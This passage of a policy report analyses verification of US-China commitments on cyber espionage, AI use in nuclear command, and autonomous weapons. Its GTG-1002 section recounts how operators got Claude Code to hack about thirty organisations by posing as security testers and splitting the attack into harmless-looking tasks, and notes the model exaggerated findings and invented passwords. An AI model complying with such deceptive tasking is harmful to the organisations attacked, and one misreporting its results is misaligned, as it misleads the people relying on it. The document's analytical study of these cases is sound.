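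Washington then turned to penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged another government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. The officers were in China, out of its reach, but the indictment made their names and methods public. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September, the week before Xi arrived, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

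The timing makes it likely that China agreed in order to avoid sanctions, though Beijing never said so. Obama kept the threat open at the press conference, saying the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that he would sanction hackers for past or future thefts. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings were backed by no such penalty. In 2015 the United States had raised the loss China could expect if it was caught, and the expected loss was also what had mattered in most of the gas cases.

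### Counting break-ins

FireEye's study, published nine months after the agreement, is the most detailed public evidence on whether China complied. FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It drew on investigations of break-ins, customer networks it monitored, and data from its security products. It counted 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network), 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

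The monthly number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014. It dipped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment, but by then it had been falling for a year. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the total fall at 90 percent in two years and reports that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

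The hacking continued after the agreement. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye lists ten cases or clusters of cases from this period, with targets including four semiconductor firms, an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. It does not report seeing intruders take company files from the network in any of these cases after the agreement, though in two they seemed to be preparing files to take.

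FireEye had little commercial reason to announce that a threat was shrinking, which makes the decline more believable. But the count is a poor measure of compliance because it includes every successful intrusion, whether permitted spying on a weapons programme or forbidden theft for a competitor. The total could have fallen by 90 percent while the forbidden share rose.

### Why the number fell

The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reforms of the armed forces and the state, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure, but does not rank these causes. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reports that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view.

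Military reorganisation is a plausible cause of the decline in hacking, but the dates fit only partly. Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, shortly before the decline. The larger change, which moved military hacking into a new Strategic Support Force, came at the end of 2015, probably after most of the decline. The anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better. It began soon after Xi took power in late 2012 and was aimed partly at officials who used state resources for their own ends, so officers who hacked companies for private customers would have had good reason to stop.

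FireEye may also have counted fewer break-ins because the hackers became better at hiding. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, but another broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States for two years without changing its tools. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups, so concealment probably explains some of the fall but not most of it.

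Some of the hacking moved to other countries, so China's promise to the United States may have left them worse off. One group seems to have stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and went on to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Reuters (2016) also quotes a researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, who saw a burst of new activity against Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015.

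The decline began within about a month of the American indictments of May 2014. If the indictments were the main cause, the agreement may have added little, but it is hard to separate their effects. The same pressure produced both the decline and the agreement, and the agreement let Beijing trade restraint for the absence of sanctions. It may also have kept espionage low for longer, though no study can show what would have happened in 2016 without it.

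### The accusations of 2018

The Trump administration accused China of theft in March 2018, after an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets a president respond to unfair trade practices with tariffs. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) states that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks, and that these serve China's scientific advancement, military modernisation and economic development. The 2015 agreement permitted theft for military modernisation, so the finding does not clearly establish a breach. The State Department was more cautious, saying in a statement quoted by Inside Cybersecurity that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence to the 2015 commitments.

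That November, according to Tax Notes, the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had grown over the previous five years, with a noticeable increase since 2017. The increase since 2017 is compatible with FireEye's figures, which end in mid-2016. Growth over the full five years is harder to reconcile with a 90 percent fall in the middle of that period, unless the two sources were counting different things.

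Prosecutors brought more specific charges, but an October 2018 indictment over stolen jet-engine technology covered hacking that had ended by May 2015, before Xi made his promise. A second indictment, that December, accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security in a group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, and that its hacking had continued into 2018. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated and said the government had never taken part in stealing commercial secrets. Neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

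The United States penalized China with tariffs, including tariffs on about $200 billion of imports in September 2018. But it imposed them over many complaints, including pressure on American companies to hand over technology. Beijing could hardly have expected to end the tariffs by ending the hacking, so it had little reason to return to the agreement because of them.

### How investigators infer who and why

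To show that China had violated the agreement, the United States had to establish three things, each harder to prove than the last: who had carried out an intrusion, whether the Chinese government had ordered or knowingly supported it, and whether its aim was commercial.

Private companies collected much of the public evidence on who had broken in. One of them, FireEye, had 3,100 customers in 67 countries by June 2015, according to Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Firms that found an intruder often called in FireEye's investigators, who looked for the language settings in malicious code, the hours the hackers worked, and tools or servers they had seen in earlier attacks. A hacker can fake any one of these clues to incriminate somebody else, but doing so for years without a mistake is difficult. FireEye says it never finds a "smoking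 gun" and relies on accumulating evidence.

Tracing a hacker to China does not show that the state directed him. The 72 groups FireEye studied ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and its analysts doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. In a territorial dispute, volunteers may attack the same targets as the army in the same way.

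Investigators usually had to guess the purpose from the victim and the files taken. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) relied on experts who concluded that the intrusions "align with [China's] industrial policy goals". This is only weak evidence of a commercial purpose, because the industries China wants to develop, such as aerospace and semiconductors, also matter to its armed forces. Suppose that 90 percent of commercial thefts and 60 percent of military thefts hit companies in those industries. If an investigator starts out thinking the two purposes equally likely, learning that the victim is in such an industry raises the probability of a commercial purpose from 50 percent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

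FireEye gives navigation technology as an example of what it calls a "gray area". The agreement permits a hacker to steal an American company's navigation software if his superiors give it to missile designers, but forbids the theft if they give it to a Chinese manufacturer that competes with the company. The intrusion would look the same on the victim's network in both cases. FireEye says it is difficult to characterise such espionage definitively without seeing how the data is used afterwards, and that use takes place inside China. Some Chinese state companies make both military and civilian aircraft, so the same engineers might use the software for both.

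### GTG-1002: the view from the model's owner

A company that hosts an AI model can see a hacker's instructions to the model, while investigators of ordinary hacking could rarely see a hacker's instructions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

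The operators chose a target and told Claude they worked for a security firm testing the target's defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned the target's network, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours at this stage and the person for two to ten minutes. Claude went on to collect passwords, move through the network and sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and a person decided what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A human being was still "involved" in every attack, by the wording Scott Bessent used after the Shenzhen summit.

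Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and in its shorter account it expressed "high confidence" in that attribution. Neither account explains why. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Outsiders therefore can't test the attribution. In September 2026 Anthropic used the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored" for what appears to be the same campaign.

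Other critics doubted that Claude had done as much as Anthropic claimed. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that the company had played down the human role and that the announcement was partly marketing. Anthropic gave the critics some support by acknowledging in its own report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. These are good reasons to be cautious about the 80 to 90 percent figure, which only Anthropic can check, but weaker reasons to doubt that the misuse happened, because the company had its own service records and was admitting that hackers had fooled its model.

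Even if Anthropic is right about who was responsible, its report does not show whether the campaign would have broken the 2015 promise. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search stolen data for proprietary information, which could have been intended for a Chinese competitor or for an intelligence service. The operators' instructions may not reveal their purpose, particularly when they have lied to the model about it.

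### When the attacker runs the model

Over ten days, Anthropic acted on what it saw by closing the accounts, warning victims and informing the authorities. If GTG-1002 had run a downloaded model on its own machines, investigators, like FireEye before them, would have had only the traces on the victims' networks and whatever the attackers left exposed elsewhere.

Some Chinese groups already seem to work this way, or could. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that many state-linked groups were using AI, mainly open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, according to OODA Loop. The researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. In June 2026 another security firm, Hunt.io, uncovered a campaign that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Hunt.io found it because the operators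 had left 2,431 files on a publicly accessible server. Investigators cannot rely on operators making such mistakes.

Attackers can use an open model through its developer's online service instead of downloading it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who reached DeepSeek and Qwen this way. The Chinese companies that developed those models may therefore have records of the attack. Under the 2015 agreement, Washington could have asked Beijing for electronic evidence and expected a timely answer. It is uncertain whether Beijing would hand over logs that might incriminate its own intelligence service.

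AI also weakens some of the clues FireEye relied on. FireEye asked what kind of group would have the staff and money for an operation, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack. Working hours reveal less when AI agents run all night. GTG-1002 mostly used publicly available hacking tools, which don't point to any particular author. Attackers also steal other customers' access keys to AI services, so even the company hosting the model may at first blame the wrong person.

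One group in the 2026 report, GTG-10007, would have been hard to judge under the 2015 agreement. Its members targeted about fifty organisations, studied foreign government networks and searched for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic traced them to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two as undergraduates. One was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They automated the collection of foreign military documents, which matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic does not say that the state employed them. If Washington had complained, Beijing could have replied that the members were students and that it had not knowingly supported them.

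## Promises nobody could check: missile detargeting and the verification of AI use

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin of China made a similar promise in June 1998. Both pledges covered only a setting in the missiles' computers, which the other government could not read and crews could change back within minutes. Promises about the use of AI have the same weakness, because the evidence of a breach is also inside the other side's computers.

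### Aiming missiles at the ocean

In the 1994 text, reproduced in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), the presidents pledged that their missiles "will not be targeted" after 30 May. The missiles' guidance computers use coordinates to steer, so both countries had to change what those computers held. *Mutual Detargeting*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American changes. Crews left the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles with no target information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its computer aligned, so crews gave it targets in the open ocean. Russia replaced its targeting programs with what the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, calls "zero flight missions".

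FAS estimates that crews could reverse these changes in seconds to minutes. The crews stayed on duty around the clock, according to *Nukes Without Targets* in The Moscow Times. In *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, Feiveson (2000) called the pact purely symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. This claim is hard to reconcile with FAS's account of the Trident, but on either account crews could restore the old targets in less than the half hour or so a missile takes to fly between the two countries.

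Neither government could check what the other had done. A missile aimed at Moscow looks the same as one aimed at the Arctic Ocean, and satellite images do not show what is in a computer's memory. Inspectors would have had to connect equipment to a live nuclear missile, and might have learned how to defeat it. Their findings would also have been out of date as soon as a crew entered new coordinates. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* reported that outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings, and that Russian commanders said their forces' readiness had not suffered. In June 1997, the US House of Representatives considered presidential certification of Russian detargeting, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), but a president would have had little evidence beyond Russia's word.

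Yeltsin briefly offered a pledge that inspectors could have checked. At a ceremony in Paris in May 1997, he announced that Russia would take the warheads off its missiles aimed at NATO countries. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts that his aides quickly explained he meant only to stop targeting those countries. An inspector can see whether a missile carries a warhead, and putting one back takes far longer than entering new target coordinates.

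The United States and China failed to agree on a detargeting pledge in 1997 because Beijing wanted both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to FAS (1998). China dropped this condition in 1998, and the two countries agreed not to target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Ten days later, a spokesman at a Pentagon briefing said he understood that nobody had yet worked out the details, as quoted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. He added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the pledge did not require the United States to change its practice.

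### What defenders said the pledges were worth

Clinton said the agreement with China "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. This was wrong, because a missile's target does not affect whether it launches. Defenders of the 1994 pledge made the more careful claim that a missile launched by accident would not hit anything important. But Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told the Arms Control Association that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically return to their previous targets. If he was right, the pledge protected only the Russians from an accidental launch by the other side.

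Even so, a government that wants to prevent accidents can benefit from such a promise without verification. A detargeted American missile launched by mistake would fall into the sea whether or not Moscow had checked its settings.

The other defence of detargeting was political. Jiang said the agreement showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Before the summit, South China Morning Post's *Pact 'to enhance security for both'* suggested that the deal would have little practical use but could rescue the summit as a public relations event. White House spokesman Mike McCurry called detargeting a "confidence-building measure", as the Minnesota Daily reported in 1997. American officials later listed it alongside the hotline, in a briefing kept by The American Presidency Project. But a hotline gives each government new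 information whenever the other uses it. Detargeting gave them none after the day it was announced, so a government that already distrusted the other had no reason to believe the pledge.

### What one answer costs

An agreement to limit AI training would be easier to check than detargeting, because training a leading model occupies thousands of expensive chips for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an agreement, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips outside monitored facilities if their combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s.

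Using a finished model takes far less computing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. If a model with 49 billion active parameters writes an answer of 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 English words, the calculation is

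2 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁴ ≈ 10¹⁵ operations

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as much computing as 500 billion such answers. Scher and colleagues put the training of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or five billion answers. Their proposed monitoring would begin at 10²² operations, which still equals ten million answers. The rule of two operations leaves out some computing, such as that needed to read a long question, but far too little to close the gap.

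A count of chips would not reveal such an answer either, because a general who wants advice on whether to launch a missile may need only one answer, and a few chips can generate thousands in a day. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, although it runs well below that when generating text. If 16 of them, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, ran a model that fits on them at a tenth of peak speed, they would perform 16 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰, operations in a day. That is enough for roughly 140,000 answers.

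Heavy use is easier to notice. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that models can become more capable by trying a problem many times or reasoning for longer, which sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run. The purpose of that use would still be hidden, because writing 10,000 tokens of a strike plan takes about as much computing as writing 10,000 tokens of a cookbook.

### Inspecting data centres and chips

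*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed survey of methods. It describes six possible sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would have to establish that an operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work is permitted, and that the operator is doing no other work, in known data centres or hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these checks was weakest.

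Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips over several months. They chose this scale partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computers, and they acknowledge that a model may be dangerous without computing on that scale. Most promises about use concern much smaller activities.

In a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, read the operator's records of what ran on them, and compare those records with physical measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden within work the operator has declared as inference, the running of a finished model. Over a long training run, the test catches most such cheating within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws.

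These tests work because training has a recognisable pattern. Many chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. An agreement about use needs a different test, because the permitted and the forbidden activity are both inference. Baker and colleagues also expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margin of error. Even training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they grow more alike, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

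Complete records would help more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for operators to prove that nothing undeclared ran on a known group of chips. It leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the declared work was allowed. If the method succeeds, an operator could no longer hide a job on those chips but could still misdescribe its purpose. An army with a downloaded model, however, can run it on a machine that it never declares. That machine need not contain specialised AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of tracking such chips, does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

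In hardware attestation, the chip itself helps produce the evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a secret key inside the chip can sign a record of what it ran. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have examined, without either seeing the other's data. An inspector could use this to test a secret model and learn only whether it passed. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect current versions to be hackable. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other government or its companies might have tampered with.

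Attestation could in principle cover even small-scale use. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting every copy of a model so that only monitored chips can open it, which would make all its uses traceable. This could work for a model that has never left its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model, because people already hold unencrypted copies and can run them on unmonitored chips. Devices that read the traffic between chips have the same problem, and a model small enough to run on one chip may produce hardly any traffic.

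### Logs, exercises and informants

A company that hosts a model can keep logs of what customers ask it to do, which is how Anthropic followed the GTG-1002 hackers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers programs that scan all of a company's traffic for forbidden requests. Many companies already run such programs and could fairly easily add another forbidden subject, but proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be much harder. Even perfect logs cover only the copies of the model on the company's own servers.

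Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring or controlling models in use, most of them already available from commercial providers in some form. Thirteen were adequate against users with few skills or resources. None was adequate against a state that runs models itself, and seventeen were plainly inadequate. The exact numbers should be treated with caution because Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second person checked only seven, agreeing exactly on five. The main result also follows almost automatically from the set-up, because a state that does not use commercial providers avoids their controls. Ansari gives limits on the number of requests some value even against such a state, arguing that it would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but an army that wants advice on a launch does not need that scale.

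Inspectors could also study people instead of machines. They could read a headquarters' manuals, interview its officers and attend its exercises to learn what the staff train to do and who gives the final order. These habits are harder to change quickly than a computer setting. But the hosts choose what inspectors see, and they can run different software once the inspectors leave. An officer who follows the manual in every exercise might still consult a downloaded model on a laptop during a real crisis.

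Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's consent. A stolen design document or a recruited official might reveal that a country has built AI into its targeting system, but downloading an open model involves no suspicious purchase or shipment that analysts could notice. Baker and colleagues add that outsiders find it hard to verify an intelligence agency's findings. A government that publishes its evidence may expose its source.

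Whistleblower programmes are cheap, and governments could set them up now, but they work only if somebody knows about the breach and is willing to report it. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods relying on staff would be reliable for small deployments, which need very few people. Building AI into an early-warning network takes programmers, testers and operators, any of whom might talk, whereas a staff officer can put a question to a local model without telling anyone. Whistleblowers and spies are therefore more likely to reveal a lasting system than a single forbidden use, and the lasting system is the more serious breach of a promise of self-restraint.

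More optimistic researchers expect technology to make verification easier. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could do this without making states or companies reveal their secrets. But the 2025 report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that governments might want to ban AI in nuclear systems, but leaves detecting forbidden uses to future research.

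### Could China prove that a person must authorise a launch?

Since promising in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, China has repeated the general principle. Its November 2025 white paper, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, called for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" for weapons systems. But China might refuse if the United States asked for proof that it was keeping the promise. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chinese officials considered even discussing their command system with the United States harmful to deterrence.

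The practical reason for this is that an attacker who knows which people can authorise a launch, and how their orders travel, knows whom to kill and which links to cut. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the general problem that a state may become less safe by showing that it is keeping its word.

China could start by showing American engineers a launch console whose firing circuit stays open until two officers turn their keys. The engineers could trace the wires to confirm that no software can close the circuit. To make sure the console was not a prop, the Americans could choose it at random from those in service. China could then move it to a neutral building and cover the parts irrelevant to the test. Scientists have worked on a comparable method for checking nuclear warheads, in which an instrument measures a hidden object and displays only a yes or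 a no.

This would show that people take part in a launch, but not that a person authorised it. The officers at the console turn their keys when they receive a valid order. If a computer at headquarters could issue that order by itself, the officers could carry out a launch that no person had authorised.

China would therefore also have to show that only a person can issue a valid order. It could do this by placing the software that issues orders, together with an American test, in a computer that both countries had inspected. The test would look for any way to produce a valid order without a person's key and would report only pass or fail. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre for confidential computations of this general kind. However, China could still submit one program for testing and use another.

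Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is actually running, and a determined state could easily disguise what its code is for. This seems right for the system as a whole but too strong for a single lock, because engineers can check a firing circuit by tracing its wires, without reading any code.

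Even with the lock, China could have another way to launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which could launch missiles automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack after commanders had been killed. The Washington Times reported concern that China might be considering something similar, though it cited no evidence that such a system existed. Inspectors could examine every ordinary console in China without learning whether there was a second system. To rule one out, they would need to see the whole command network, which China wants to hide.

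Proving that no AI makes the decision would be even harder. Lin describes a leader who is in the loop but knows only what AI has supplied, and this arrangement would pass every test described so far. To show that its leader was really deciding, China would have to reveal where the warnings came from and what other information the leader could consult, which are much more sensitive secrets than the design of a lock.

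The two governments could try testing behaviour instead. In an exercise, the warning system would wrongly recommend a launch, and observers would see whether the officers refused. Lin gives a suitable case from November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. He thinks an AI system that relied on the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Somebody had to look beyond that data to recognise the mistake.

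Exercises would provide only modest evidence, however. If Chinese officers caught the mistake in all 20 exercises, observers could be confident only that the failure rate was below roughly 14 percent. Officers who failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Officers being watched by foreigners would also know that no real attack was under way.

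An article in War on the Rocks proposes that nuclear states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, because automation can cause escalation whether or not a human is in the loop. This is a better goal than keeping a human in the loop, since it concerns the outcome. But the acceptable probability would have to be tiny, and no country could run enough exercises to show that it had met the limit.

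China might realistically offer the lock and a general account of how its officers check a machine's warning against other evidence. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes nuclear states for not holding sustained talks on how they would put human control into practice, and such an account would give them something to discuss. The United States would have to open its own consoles in return, and its commanders would probably raise the same objections as China's.

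## What "human control" means: the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They now agree that people must keep some control over such weapons, but disagree about what that control requires. The American and Chinese positions would both permit nearly every autonomous weapon an army is likely to want.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person switches it on. That person may not know exactly what it will hit or when, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains. A drone whose pilot decides on every strike is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

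### Twelve years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is one of its protocols. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Diplomats met informally at first, then set up a standing group of government experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

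At a review conference in 2021, most members wanted to start negotiating new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the United States, Russia, India and Israel did most to prevent it. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that favoured new law, but qualified this with "on use only". China was apparently willing to ban the use of some autonomous weapons as long as it could go on developing them, which is how the 1925 Geneva Protocol treated gas.

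In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, kept a running draft. The December 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), tells states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word used in American policy, with "control", which the Red Cross and many governments prefer.

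Delegates also argued over the term "context-appropriate." In den Bosch asked them whether a person could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, a commander who launches a weapon and walks away might still be in control of it. In September 2026, Turkey said it did not read the word "control" as setting a new standard or requiring constant, direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

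The group adopted its final text that month. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that the United States, Russia and others insisted on weakening it. They removed references to a weapon's design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people should exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

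The loss of predictability matters most for the meaning of control, because a commander who will not be watching a weapon controls it only as far as he can foresee what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had argued that the August draft's requirement of predictability helped give effect to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

### The November 2026 conference

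The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia obstructed the talks from the first day. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, adds that diplomats accused the Russians of bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise.

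On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, again by consensus. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

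Accounts differ on which states wanted binding rules. WGCU puts France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted them on a strict timetable, while Antena 3 puts both countries among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) counts nearly 100 states in favour of binding rules and names the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents.

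China said it would support, or at least consider, a new protocol, according to Antena 3. American delegates told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. Their statement gives some support to Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, though the presidents could have discussed the subject without agreeing on a rule.

### The American and Chinese definitions

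Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with any autonomous functions, including armed drones flown remotely. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development starts and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

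"Appropriate" has no clear definition. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the term was flexible, and that human judgement did not require manual control of the weapon. It said broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon was enough.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also approved a bill that would make the standard more specific. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it chose its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

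China set out its definition in a paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

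An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must be able to comply with the laws of war.

If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, China has renounced very little. Adding an off switch would take almost any design out of the unacceptable category. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and a general would seem to have little reason to want a weapon that he could not stop and that might learn unexpected behavior.

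China's general statements are more demanding. The South China Morning Post's *A future with 'killer robots'?* reports that in 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said great powers in particular should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". But restraint in developing weapons is a vaguer promise than a ban on using them, and China's definition would let it develop nearly anything.

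The American standard applies to every weapon with autonomous functions and concerns how much judgement people exercise. Under the Chinese definition, only a small class of these weapons is forbidden, and people should be able to suspend the rest.

### Three systems, two tests

The first case is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, detects enemy radars and dives onto one whose signal matches an entry in its library. Suppose nobody can call it back after launch.

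Under the American directive, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. It could well pass, because the commander exercises judgement when he chooses the area, the time and the kind of target. Under the Chinese definition, the munition is lethal, works alone after launch and can't be stopped, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the Harpy falls into neither of China's two categories. It lacks some of the five characteristics, but it doesn't qualify as acceptable because nobody can suspend it. A version with a recall button would be acceptable.

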